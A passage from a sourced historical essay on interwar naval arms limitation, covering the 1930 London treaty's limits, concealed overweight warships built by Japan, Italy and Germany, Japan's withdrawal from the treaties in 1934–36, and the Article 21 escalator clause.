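By then the five powers had closed the loophole. On 22 April 1930, while the *Ryujo* was still under construction, they signed a new treaty in London (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Article 3 redefined an aircraft carrier as "any surface vessel of war, whatever its displacement," designed solely to carry aircraft and able to launch and land them. The *Ryujo* now counted against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier quota. Japan had accepted the drawbacks of a very small carrier to gain an exemption that ended before the launch. The loss of the exemption may partly explain the second hangar, since a ship that used up quota anyway might as well carry more aircraft, but History of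 War gives only the navy's dissatisfaction with the small air group as the reason.

The Washington Treaty allowed navies to design carriers below its 10,000-ton threshold, but not to misreport their weight. Navypedia lists the *Ryujo* at nearly 10,000 tons, against a declared 8,000.

The new definition still depended on the word "exclusive", so a cruiser with a flight deck would not count as a carrier. The negotiators anticipated this and allowed such cruisers, but limited them to a quarter of total cruiser tonnage in each of the three largest navies, or about 81,000 tons for the United States. They also banned landing decks on existing capital ships.

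### The London limits of 1930

Britain and the United States settled most of their cruiser dispute before the London conference opened. In 1929 President Hoover's administration looked for a "yardstick", a formula that would convert cruisers of different types into a common unit. The General Board replied that any such formula would be extremely complicated and that displacement alone measured strength just as well. The idea faded, and the two governments bargained over numbers of ships instead. Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50, and the United States reduced its own from 23 heavy cruisers to 21 and then, at the conference, to 18.

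Those last three ships mattered to Britain because Japan wanted 70% of the American strength. Seventy percent of 21 heavy cruisers would give Japan nearly 15, the number Britain planned for itself.

The treaty split cruisers by gun calibre, as the British had wanted at Geneva. Heavy cruisers had guns of more than 6.1 inches and light cruisers had smaller ones. These were the most that each navy could have in completed ships on 31 December 1936:

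| Tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan was allowed 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100% in submarines. The total across the four classes was 69.8%, almost exactly what the Japanese navy had asked for. The heavy cruiser ratio was the most contentious, and the Americans made a further concession on it. They agreed not to complete their sixteenth ship before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Until 1936, Japan's twelve heavy cruisers would therefore face fifteen American ones totalling 150,000 tons, a tonnage ratio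 of 72%.

The same treaty postponed nearly all new capital ships until the end of 1936. The Americans gave up three old ones and kept fifteen, the British gave up five and kept fifteen, and the Japanese gave up one and kept nine.

Dividing cruisers by gun calibre created a new limit that navies could build up to. A light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, so a navy could build a full-sized hull and fit it with smaller guns. A reader's comment on Naval Gazing gives the example of Japan's Mogami class, which had 6-inch guns on turret rings sized for 8-inch mounts so that the navy could swap them later. This was lawful as long as the smaller guns stayed in place and the ship weighed what Japan declared.

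### Small ships and the duty to report

Article 8 exempted some vessels from all of these limits. Warships of more than 600 tons and up to 2,000 were exempt only if they carried no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches and no more than four guns above 3 inches, and could go no faster than 20 knots. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt unconditionally, so a country could build as many as it liked, including fast ones armed with torpedoes.

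The French and the Italians had warned about this during the conference, arguing that a torpedo boat of 400 or 500 tons could be a formidable addition to a fleet. The Italians would have put the line as low as 100 tons. The Japanese particularly favoured 600, and had asked for 700 at Geneva.

Japan then used the exemption for its Chidori-class torpedo boats. It designed them to stay below 600 tons and armed them with torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns, the calibre used on full-sized destroyers. The weight of these weapons high on a small hull made the boats unstable, and in March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm. Like the *Ryujo*, the class was lawful under the treaty but badly designed.

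The new reporting duty also did not cover exempt vessels, such as a torpedo boat of 600 tons. Article 10 required each government to tell the others the type, standard displacement, length, beam, draught and largest gun of any cruiser, destroyer or submarine within a month of laying it down, and again within a month of completing it. Capital ships and carriers remained under the 1922 rule, which required prompt notice but set no deadline. Under Article 10, failing to report a ship on time was itself a breach, so a rival that spotted an unreported cruiser no longer had to prove that it was too large. But the duty still relied on each navy's own figures, without inspection.

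### Why France and Italy stayed outside

France and Italy signed the London treaty, though Ramold writes that they did not. They did not join Part III, which set the tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The rest of the treaty, including the new carrier definition and the reporting duty, would bind them once they ratified it.

Italy asked for the right to a fleet as large as France's in every class, as it already had in capital ships. It did not expect to build that many ships soon, but it wanted the principle accepted. France refused because it had coasts on two seas and colonies overseas, and its prime minister, André Tardieu, told the conference that the navy must be able to carry troops to any part of the empire. Equality with Italy would in practice have left France weaker in the Mediterranean, so no pair of figures could satisfy both countries.

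The French grew more anxious because Germany was designing a new long-range raider that, on paper, met the Versailles treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 11-inch guns for German warships. France announced plans for a fleet of about 725,000 tons and would accept less only in return for a promise of help if it were attacked. The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, offered at most to consider a pact under which the powers would consult each other, and on 30 March the British government ruled out any further military commitment. On 9 April Italy refused for the last time to give up its claim to parity with France, and France replied that it needed a margin over Italy of at least 240,000 tons.

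This left Britain exposed, because its route to India ran through the Mediterranean between two navies that could build as many cruisers and submarines as they could afford. Britain accepted limits only with an escape clause, Article 21, which let any of the three limited powers exceed its tonnage if an outsider's new construction threatened it. Hall concludes that the treaties' breakdown showed the weakness of a system that was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. Ships like the *Ryujo* and the Chidori class exploited the technical gaps, which the powers could at least try to close with better definitions. Better drafting could not have settled the quarrel between France and Italy, which was about rank and security.

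## Concealed violations, 1922 to 1939

Japan, Italy and Germany each built warships that were heavier than the limits allowed and reported them to the other powers as lawful.

Whether a ship broke a treaty depends on what its government had agreed to when construction began. The Washington limits of 10,000 tons for a cruiser and 35,000 for a battleship bound Japan and Italy until the end of 1936. The 1930 London limits on total tonnage of smaller warships bound Japan but not Italy. Germany had signed neither treaty, but its 1935 naval agreement with Britain placed it under the same rules, according to the history site Navy General Board.

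### Declared and actual weights

Estimates of the true weights differ by a few hundred tons for some classes and by thousands for others. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts Japan's Myoko-class cruiser *Nachi* at about 11,250 tons, while Military Wiki's *Myōkō class cruiser* gives 11,633 for the class. Comando Supremo's *Zara Class* puts Italy's Zara-class cruisers at least 1,300 tons over the treaty limit, and Navypedia puts them about 1,500 over.

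The figures for Japan's next two classes are less certain. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that Japan had understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, but he gave no figure for each class. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* (1942), a wartime recognition card for the Takao class, lists the 9,850 tons that Japan had declared. The division's *Mogami Class* card (1942) gives 8,500 tons as the official weight and 14,000 as the estimate. Japan had rearmed the Mogamis with 8-inch guns by then, so the estimate overstates how heavy they were when new.

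| Ships | Begun | Limit in force, tons | Declared, tons | Actual, tons | Source for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko class, Japan | 1924 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,250 to 11,633 | Weapons and Warfare; Military Wiki |
| Takao class, Japan | 1927 | 10,000 | 9,850 | at most about 12,850 | Division of Naval Intelligence; Hoffman |
| Zara class, Italy | 1929 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,500 | Comando Supremo; Navypedia |
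| Mogami class, Japan | 1931 | 10,000, and 100,450 for all light cruisers | 8,500 | 14,000 (1942 estimate, after rearming) | Division of Naval Intelligence |
| *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, Italy | 1934 | 35,000 | 35,000 | over 40,000 | standard naval references |
| *Bismarck*, Germany | 1936 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 41,700 | Weapons and Warfare |

Whether Italy's battleships violated a treaty depended on when Italy began building them. In the Washington treaty, as ibiblio reproduces it, Italy reserved the right to use its capital ship tonnage however it liked, as long as it stayed within its total and built no ship above 35,000 tons. The *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* exceeded the 35,000-ton limit. Italy began two more ships of the same class, the *Roma* and the *Impero*, in 1938, after the Washington treaty had lapsed and before Italy joined its successor, so those two ships broke no treaty.

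### Deliberate and accidental excess

The *Nachi* was overweight partly by choice and partly by accident. The original design was exactly at the treaty limit, but during construction the navy replaced the twin torpedo tubes with triple ones and added deckhouses for the crew. The Naval General Staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons and bring the ship to 12,350 on trial with part of its fuel aboard, so it knew the ship would exceed the limit. The *Nachi* actually displaced 13,338 metric tons on trial. About a third of the growth over the original design was deliberate. Japan had weighed the ship and knew the result, so its false declaration was deliberate.

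Italy's designers tried to get the Zara class down to 10,000 tons by leaving out the torpedo tubes and fitting lighter machinery, according to Navypedia, but the ships were still too heavy. Italy declared 10,000 tons anyway, without the asterisk that the US Navy had put beside its two overweight carriers. The *Bismarck*'s 19% excess is too large for careless construction to explain.

Japan had little of its carrier quota left, and it also prepared for a future without limits by building ships that it could later convert into aircraft carriers. The 1930 treaty exempted naval support ships from the tonnage totals if they were slow and lightly armed and had no means of landing aircraft. Japan designed several tenders, which supply and repair submarines or seaplanes, so that a shipyard could add a flight deck. The submarine tender *Taigei* entered service in 1934 and became the carrier *Ryuho*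 in 1942. Two passenger liners that Japan began building in 1939 became the carriers *Hiyo* and *Junyo*.

These conversions were probably lawful. Article XIV of the Washington treaty had banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for warlike armament, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches, but it had expired before Japan began building the liners. No similar article covered tenders. The treaties classified a ship by its current form, so a tender counted as a tender until the shipyard started work on the flight deck. The preparation shortened the time Japan needed to build up its carrier force once it was free to do so, and rivals could have confirmed the preparation only by seeing the plans.

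### What rivals could see

With no inspectors, each government had to check the others' reports by its own means. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* calls this the traditional method, which relied on people such as military attachés, officers posted to embassies. Around the time of the Washington conference, American naval attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on the English- and Japanese-language press and the Japanese navy's professional journals, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security site. These sources were useful for learning that a ship existed but much less useful for learning its weight, since a navy that lied to other governments was unlikely to publish the true figure in its own journals.

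A rival could also work out a ship's weight from its dimensions, but only if those dimensions were true. The American card for the Mogami class gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and an average draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size would displace about 15,900 tons of seawater. A cruiser's slender hull fills only a little over half of such a box, which gives about 8,500 tons, the figure Japan declared. A 14,000-ton hull would have to fill 88% of the box, as a barge's might. The draught on the card therefore matches Japan's declaration, not the American estimate printed beside it.

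A good photograph shows a cruiser's length and beam, but its draught, like a battleship's, varied with the fuel it carried. The Mogami class could carry 2,400 tons of oil, more than the hidden excess tonnage of the *Nachi* or a Zara-class cruiser.

The estimates were often far off. In October 1942, ten months into the war, the Americans were still printing Japan's own displacement figure for the Takao class, fifteen years after Japan began the first ships. Excess displacement could go undetected for longer than the treaty lasted. *Navy General Board* reports that Britain and the United States expected Japan's next battleships, begun after the limits expired, to displace at least 43,000 tons. The ships displaced well over 60,000.

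The best evidence came from an accident in August 1936, when aviation fuel exploded aboard the *Gorizia*, a Zara-class cruiser stationed off Spain during the civil war, and blew out part of its bow. The ship had to put in at the British base in Gibraltar for repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, dockyard workers and naval personnel easily established that it was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had claimed. They quietly reported this to their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with the Italian government.

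### Why governments kept quiet

Navy General Board explains the general silence by the seriousness of the charge. The treaties required each government to state what it was building, so accusing a government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, with consequences far beyond naval affairs. A government needed solid evidence to do that, and usually had none. This is a good explanation for the silence over the Japanese cruisers, but not over the *Gorizia*, because Britain had evidence from its own dockyard and the Washington treaty still had more than four months to run.

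In that case Britain probably had other priorities. It had opposed Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, which ended that May, and relations were poor. It also wanted Italy to join the new London treaty of 1936. Eden may have thought a quarrel over 1,500 tons would do more harm than good, though this is an inference from the timing.

Italy joined the treaty on 2 December 1938. The Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reported that Britain gave the Italian ambassador a note the same day. The treaty by then allowed battleships of 45,000 tons, but Britain said it did not intend to build any above 40,000 unless another European country did. The condition of this restraint pledge had already failed, because Germany was building the *Bismarck* at 41,700 tons and Italy's own *Littorio* class was also over 40,000. Britain gave no sign of knowing this, and a conditional pledge depends on accurate information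 about what others are doing.

Britain may have preferred not to look for German violations. Weapons and Warfare argues that doubts about the *Bismarck* were politically inconvenient while the government was appeasing Hitler. A close study might also have led to the conclusion that Britain should cheat too, which it was unwilling to do, and trusting the Germans was easier. Some people in London suspected cheating, judging by the quotation Maiolo used as the title of *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996), a study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy.

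Britain may have feared that an accusation would end the agreement, which kept the German fleet much smaller than its own. Germany had reasons to keep it too. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, testified at Nuremberg that the agreement had pleased the whole service, because Germany no longer had to compete senselessly with the leading sea power and could rebuild gradually (testimony reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website). Raeder was on trial for planning a war of aggression, so he had a strong reason to sound content with a small fleet. But if his account was even partly true, Britain could have asked about the *Bismarck* without much risk of losing the agreement.

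Britain was sometimes more willing to complain. It protested over American gun elevation, and John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes British complaints that other American modernisation work broke the treaty. These complaints were easier to make because the work was public and Britain could dispute the meaning of a clause without accusing a friendly government of lying.

### How much the cheating mattered

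The excess tonnage was small compared with the fleets as a whole. If all eight ships of the Myoko and Takao classes were 1,500 tons too heavy, Japan gained 12,000 tons. At Hoffman's maximum of 3,000 tons each, it gained 24,000. These gains equal 1.6% and 3.1% of Japan's treaty limits for all types of warship, which added up to about 763,000 tons. Italy began or rebuilt 672,000 tons of warships between 1922 and June 1940, according to Brian Sullivan's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. The four Zaras and the first two Littorios were together at least 16,000 tons too heavy, or about 2.4% of that total.

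The effect was much larger within a single class of ship. Adding the hidden 12,000 tons to Japan's heavy cruiser allowance raises it from 60% of the American allowance to 67%, and adding 24,000 tons raises it to 74%. The Japanese navy may therefore have secretly reached, or come close to, the 70% heavy cruiser ratio that its diplomats had failed to get.

The extra tons improved Japan's heavy cruisers but, as Hoffman points out, did not give it more of them. The Myoko class carried as many guns as the thinly armoured American *Pensacola*, of about the same calibre, and was four knots faster. Hoffman's point is weaker for the Mogami class, because the 1930 treaty capped the total tonnage of light cruisers. If each of the four ships was 1,500 tons heavier than declared, Japan kept 6,000 tons of quota that it should have used up, enough for another small cruiser.

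Hoffman finds no sign that the extra weight decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, and notes that the Americans won nearly all the later surface actions. Three of Italy's four Zaras sank at the Battle of Cape Matapan in 1941, and Sullivan writes that Italian battleships never hit anything with their main guns. The *Bismarck* offers the strongest evidence that extra weight helped. In May 1941 it forced the *Prince of Wales*, which Britain had designed to the 35,000-ton limit, to break off an engagement, although the British ship was new and its gun turrets kept failing.

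The dates suggest that the cheating did not destroy the treaties. Japan began the Myoko class in 1924, and the treaty system lasted another twelve years and expanded in 1930. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and walked out of the last conference on 15 January 1936, before Germany laid down the *Bismarck* that July and the *Gorizia* reached Gibraltar in August. Italy had begun the *Littorio* two months before Japan's notice, but its true weight was still secret.

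No country that kept to the limits left in protest at one that did not, which weakens the claim that concealed violations ended the treaties. Japan, which had been cheating for a decade, was the first to leave. Britain, France and the United States, which felt bound by the limits according to Navy General Board, went on to sign a new treaty. Thomas Buckley's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer places most of the major violations in the 1930s, when Japan, Italy and Germany were already turning against the wider postwar settlement. Japan's stated grievance was its ratio. It demanded what the U.S. Naval Institute describes as a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies, and accurate reports of cruiser weights would not have met that demand.

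## Japan's withdrawal, 1930 to 1936

Japan gained a good deal from the naval treaties. They capped the fleet it feared most, kept the United States from fortifying Guam and the Philippines, and spared Japan the expense of a building race that Kato Tomosaburo had expected it to lose. Japan still gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty.

### The right of supreme command

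The 1930 London compromise gave Japan close to 70% overall and parity in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted on 70% in heavy cruisers too, arguing that the empire's honour and safety required it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that a refusal would start an arms race Japan could not win. In London, Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Hamaguchi then went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. Kato Kanji gave way and the delegates signed.

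The quarrel then turned to the constitution of 1889. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to fix their peacetime size. The chiefs of staff advised him directly on matters of command, without going through the cabinet, while his ministers advised him on nearly everything else. The constitution did not specify who should advise him on the size of the fleet. Hamaguchi's government treated this as a question of budgets and diplomacy, and so as the cabinet's responsibility. Kato Kanji's supporters argued that the staff's war plan could work only with enough cruisers, so the cabinet could not set the number without the staff's consent. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, took up this argument in parliament to bring Hamaguchi down.

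Kato Kanji resigned in June 1930. In October the Privy Council, the senior advisers who reviewed treaties, approved the text after Hamaguchi had enlisted the emperor's help again. Six weeks later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound in August 1931. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, considers the treaty a major reason the military faction prevailed over civilian government in Japan.

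Opponents in both countries regarded the compromise as temporary. The US Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9. Senator Hale had wanted to add a statement that 10:7 was a temporary expedient and that 10:6 was still the true measure of equality between the two navies. The treaty provided for another conference in 1935.

### Manchuria and the purge

On 18 September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria attacked Chinese forces without the cabinet's approval, and the army then occupied the region. This violated the Nine-Power Treaty, signed at the same Washington conference as the naval treaty, in which Japan and eight other countries had promised to respect China's territory. In February 1932 Stimson wrote to Senator Borah that all the Washington treaties were connected and that breaking one endangered the rest. He was in effect claiming a condition that the naval treaty did not contain.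 The United States did not act on this claim, and no power called the conference that Article XXI allowed.

On 15 May 1932 young naval officers shot dead Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the Seiyukai's criticism of Hamaguchi two years earlier. The court sent them to prison. Time's *Japan All Honorable Men* contrasted this with the death sentence given to the civilian who had attacked Hamaguchi. It reprinted an unnamed senior naval figure's explanation that if even one of the officers had been sentenced to death, "unrest would have developed" in the navy. The officers' lighter sentences gave politicians reason to fear defending the treaties.

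In early 1933, not all of the navy's leaders had decided to leave the Washington and London treaties. Japan was then breaking with the League of Nations over Manchuria, and Admiral Nagano Osami was the naval delegate at the League's disarmament conference in Geneva. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, he wished to stay at the conference chiefly to show that Japan wanted to remain in the treaties. Three years later he led the Japanese delegation out of the last naval conference.

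In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, removed the officers who had supported the treaties. A Japanese study of the purge, *昭和初年における海軍条約派の退潮* ("The Decline of the Treaty Faction in the Early Showa Years"), follows the case of Vice-Admiral Hori Teikichi, whom colleagues rated among the navy's most gifted officers. The navy forced him to retire at the end of the purge. New regulations in October 1933 gave the Naval General Staff the leading role in setting the fleet's strength, which settled the dispute of 1930 in its favour. The navy ministry's press office meanwhile published many pamphlets arguing the navy's case to the public, according to *Return to great power competition* (2022).

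### American ships within the limits

American shipbuilding strengthened the case against the treaties, although they permitted every ship. The United States had never built all the ships it was allowed. President Hoover opposed naval expansion, and in 1930 Congress ignored a bill to spend more than $500 million building up to the treaty limits. Roosevelt reversed the policy in 1933 by spending nearly $250 million on new warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years to bring the navy up to treaty strength.

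Japan could not match new American construction under the London treaty because it had almost reached its own limit. Hall reports that at the end of 1933 Japan was 600 tons short of that limit, while the United States was 157,280 tons short. Subtracting these gaps from the 1930 ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines gives Japan about 99% of the American tonnage, or about 89% if aircraft carriers are included. These percentages are rough, because the figures may leave out ships past their replacement age. As the Americans built up to their limit, Japan would fall from near equality to the 70% it had agreed to.

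Japan's demands grew in the same years. In December 1932 it proposed ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, or 73% and 83%, with equality in other classes. A year later Kato Kanji wrote in the press that equality of armaments was "the prerogative of every independent nation". In June 1934, according to an American embassy report that Hall cites, every officer of captain's rank or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty, though "every" is hard to believe. The stated reason for the petition was that the senior men feared younger officers might otherwise act more hastily.

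Captain Shimomura Shosuke, whom the naval staff sent to Washington and London that summer, told the American attaché in Tokyo that no delegate who signed a treaty keeping the existing ratio could return to Japan to live. The deaths of two prime ministers made this easy to believe, though negotiators often claim that politics at home limits what they can accept. In early September the Supreme War Council's decision to end the treaty and claim naval equality went to the emperor for approval.

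### The common upper limit

In London in October 1934, Japan proposed the same tonnage limit for every navy, with each country free to build less. It also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it classed as offensive weapons, and to keep submarines, which it considered defensive. If the other powers kept their battleships, Japan wanted up to 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice its 1930 allowance.

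An American account reproduced by ibiblio describes Japan's demand for parity as changing the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. A 3-3-3 ratio would have required the two larger navies to scrap ships until they matched Japan, while 5-5-5 would have allowed Japan to build up to their level.

Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, argued that equal fleets would not give equal security, because a country's safety also depended on its coastline, its bases and its distance from rivals. "It is not possible to change geography," he told the final session in January 1936. The Japanese navy held that an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's strength, so by its rule equal fleets would have left neither country able to attack the other, which for Japan was an argument for parity. But the United States also had to defend the Philippines, and equal fleets would have left it no realistic way of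 relieving them. It had interests in China too, where Japan was already expanding.

Britain also wanted more ships. In June 1934 it told the Americans that it once again wanted seventy cruisers, because it now had to consider Germany as well as Japan. The American delegates, who had come to propose a 20% cut for everyone, were "greatly surprised and shocked". They would not reopen the ratios for Britain, since that would reopen them for Japan too. In Hall's view, the Americans held firm because they believed they could outbuild Japan, so they preferred no treaty to a worse one, provided that Japan took the blame for ending it.

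In November Britain proposed a compromise in which it would recognise Japan's equal status, while each power would separately declare a building programme that roughly kept the existing ratio. Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo replied that Japan could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". The British then privately suggested what they called a sloping line, under which Japan's declared programmes would not bind it by treaty. Japan would stay near its present strength until 1942 and could then close the gap more quickly. The Japanese discussed the details but had no instructions to agree, and the British did not tell the Americans about the suggestion. Matsudaira said that Japan might continue the freeze on Pacific fortifications, the part of the 1922 bargain that protected Japan most directly.

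### Notice and walkout

On 24 November 1934, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, said in a speech in Philadelphia that Japan would soon give notice to end the Washington Treaty. The navy celebrated when the government's decision became official in December. Admirals sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

Saito delivered the formal notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the Article XXIII deadline for ending the treaty on 31 December 1936. The London treaty of 1930 expired on the same day without any notice. In an accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he said that Japan rejected the ratio system, did not intend to expand its navy aggressively and hoped for a new agreement. He also said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that all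 had refused. Joint notice would have had the same legal effect but spread the responsibility.

The American government did not dispute Japan's right to leave. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret and noted that the treaty would remain in force for two more years, during which the powers could negotiate. The day before, Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, had advised against punishing Japan for something it "has a legal right to do". He added that Japan's illegal act had been breaking the Nine-Power Treaty. Japan followed the exit clause exactly, though its overweight cruisers had broken the tonnage limits for years.

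The last conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan's Foreign Office wanted to keep trying to persuade the others, while naval spokesmen wanted an early break, according to a Tokyo newspaper report in the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936). On 15 January 1936, after the other powers had again rejected the common upper limit, Nagano's delegation withdrew. Japan's existing obligations still ran to the end of the year, but the withdrawal ended any chance that it would join a successor treaty, and the remaining powers negotiated one without it.

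### Explanations of the withdrawal

Lionel Fatton's *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017) attributes the withdrawal to Japan's political institutions. Fatton argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy, whose duty was to oppose limits it thought endangered the country. He blames a political system, with defects dating from the early Meiji period in the late nineteenth century, that let the navy impose this view on the government. This explains why nobody overruled the admirals in 1934. It does less to explain the timing, because the government overruled them under the same constitution in 1922 and 1930.

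*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace a struggle between the Navy Ministry, which supported arms limitation, and the Naval General Staff, which increasingly opposed it. Osumi's purge and the 1933 regulations fit this account well, and it includes the change over time that Fatton's lacks. But it explains who won within the navy better than why the cabinet, the diplomats and the court gave in. It also does not explain the size of the demand. The navy had wanted 70% since 1907, according to a Japan Society review of Asada's later book, and a 70% fleet was enough for defence under the staff's own doctrine.

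Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), stresses Japan's ambitions in East Asia, which made the American fleet an obstacle. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer similarly holds that Japan's security depended on settling its claims on the Asian mainland as well as on the naval balance. Rivalry over China explains why the Americans wouldn't consider parity, but it explains the Japanese navy's behaviour less well. The army had conquered Manchuria, and its main worry there was the Soviet Union. Hall notes that tension on the Soviet border helped the army compete with the navy for money, which gave the admirals a reason to emphasise the American threat whether or not they expected a war over China. Nagano still wanted to stay within the treaties more than a year after the invasion, which is also hard to reconcile with a direct link between Japan's ambitions in China and its withdrawal.

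Resentment of the unequal ratio best explains why Japan went from demanding 70% to demanding full parity. Kato Kanji had called the American plan an unequal treaty in 1921, and millions of Japanese who knew nothing about cruisers could understand 5:5:3. But this resentment existed throughout the treaty's life, so it does not explain the timing by itself. Britain's offer of equal status with a smaller building programme partly tested how much status mattered. Japan could have accepted if it had wanted only the appearance of equality, but it refused. The test was imperfect because the offer still tied Japan to an inferior fleet, which was precisely Matsudaira's objection.

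The tonnage figures help explain the timing of Japan's withdrawal. Until 1933 the treaties put Japan at little disadvantage, since the Americans were not building and Japan could stay close to them within its quota. Once Roosevelt began to fill the American quota, the limits kept Japan from expanding its fleet while the United States caught up and passed it. Leaving would free Japan to build, but it would also free the United States, which had far more steel and shipyards. Kato Tomosaburo had seen this danger, but by 1934 he was dead, Osumi had retired the officers who shared Kato's view, and a politician who repeated the argument had reason to fear for his life.

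### The two years of warning

Neither Japan's notice nor its walkout surprised anyone. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* described "a measure of relief" among delegates tired of Nagano's persistence. The *Washington Post* found no cause for excitement, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed a naval race. Part of the reason was confidence that Britain and the United States would win such a race. Warship orders had also become politically attractive because governments now saw them as a way to create jobs, rather than as the burden on the economy they had seemed in 1921.

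Japan's notice of withdrawal changed American building plans little. Congress had passed the Vinson-Trammell Act nine months earlier, and the ships it authorised were within the limits Japan was abandoning. The US Navy spent the two-year notice period carrying out the act. After Japan's walkout, the British naval journalist Hector Bywater wrote that completion of the American programme was now inevitable and would give the United States the world's largest navy by 1942, according to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*. Japan's departure thus removed any reason for Congress to stop short of completing the programme.

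Britain was slower. In July 1934 the Treasury refused to pay for the Admiralty's full programme, and the Admiralty withdrew its plans for a year because it expected Japan's behaviour in the coming talks to justify them. The 1935-36 budget therefore contained no money for modernising ships or building beyond the regular programme. According to Hall, it took two years of argument after November 1933 for the government to fully commit to rebuilding the navy, so about half of the warning period had passed by then.

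In October 1934, before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, its Naval General Staff asked designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which the treaty prohibited. The design became the *Yamato*.

Britain, Japan and the United States all kept the most visible limit, the ban on new capital ships, until the treaty expired, although game theory suggests that cooperation should have begun to unravel as soon as the end date was certain. Britain laid down the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States began the *North Carolina* that October. Japan, which had ended the treaty, laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, almost seven years after Saito delivered the notice.

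## Escalator clauses and the end of the treaties, 1930 to 1939

Article 21 of the London treaty of 1930 let a government worried about its security build beyond its treaty limits, whereas the 1922 treaty had only let it call a conference, at which any other power could block a change.

### How Article 21 worked

Britain had made this right its condition for accepting limits while France and Italy stayed outside Part III, which capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) calls the clause an afterthought that Britain, the United States and Japan devised after France and Italy failed to settle their differences.

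Only those three governments could invoke Article 21, and only against new construction by a power outside Part III. An American programme therefore could not justify a Japanese increase, or the reverse. As in 1922, each government judged for itself whether its security was "materially affected". It had to tell the other two which classes of ship it would increase, by how much and why. Under the treaty text on NavWeaps, it could then go ahead at once without their agreement.

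The other two governments could then make "a proportionate increase" in the same class, whether or not the outsider's ships threatened them. If Britain added 15,000 tons of destroyers because of Italy, the United States could add 15,000 and Japan 10,550. This preserved the negotiated ratios, but it also meant that a quarrel in the Mediterranean could lead to larger fleets in the Pacific. The three governments had to consult each other, but consultation could not stop the increase.

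The treaty divided cruisers into heavy and light, and the wording was unclear about whether a country could respond to an increase in one type by building the other. If Britain added light cruisers, for example, the United States might want to add heavy ones. The American Navy Secretary, Charles Adams, thought the treaty allowed this, but Admiral Pratt and Senator Reed, who had both been at the London conference, disagreed.

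### The clause in use, 1936

Diplomatic documents support newspaper reports from 1936 and 1937 that Britain and Japan both invoked Article 21, although according to one doctoral dissertation no power ever did.

In May 1936 Britain told the Americans that it wanted to keep more cruisers and destroyers than the treaty allowed, and hoped to arrange this by friendly negotiation. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, preferred that Britain invoke Article 21, and reserved the American right to a proportionate number of destroyers. Britain invoked the article on 15 July and, according to Papers Past's *Naval Strength*, announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers (ships old enough to replace) above its 150,000-ton limit. The New Zealand Herald reports that Britain did this because other European navies had begun or planned more than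 seventy submarines, and it had only 27 new destroyers due to replace 117 old ones. The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount.

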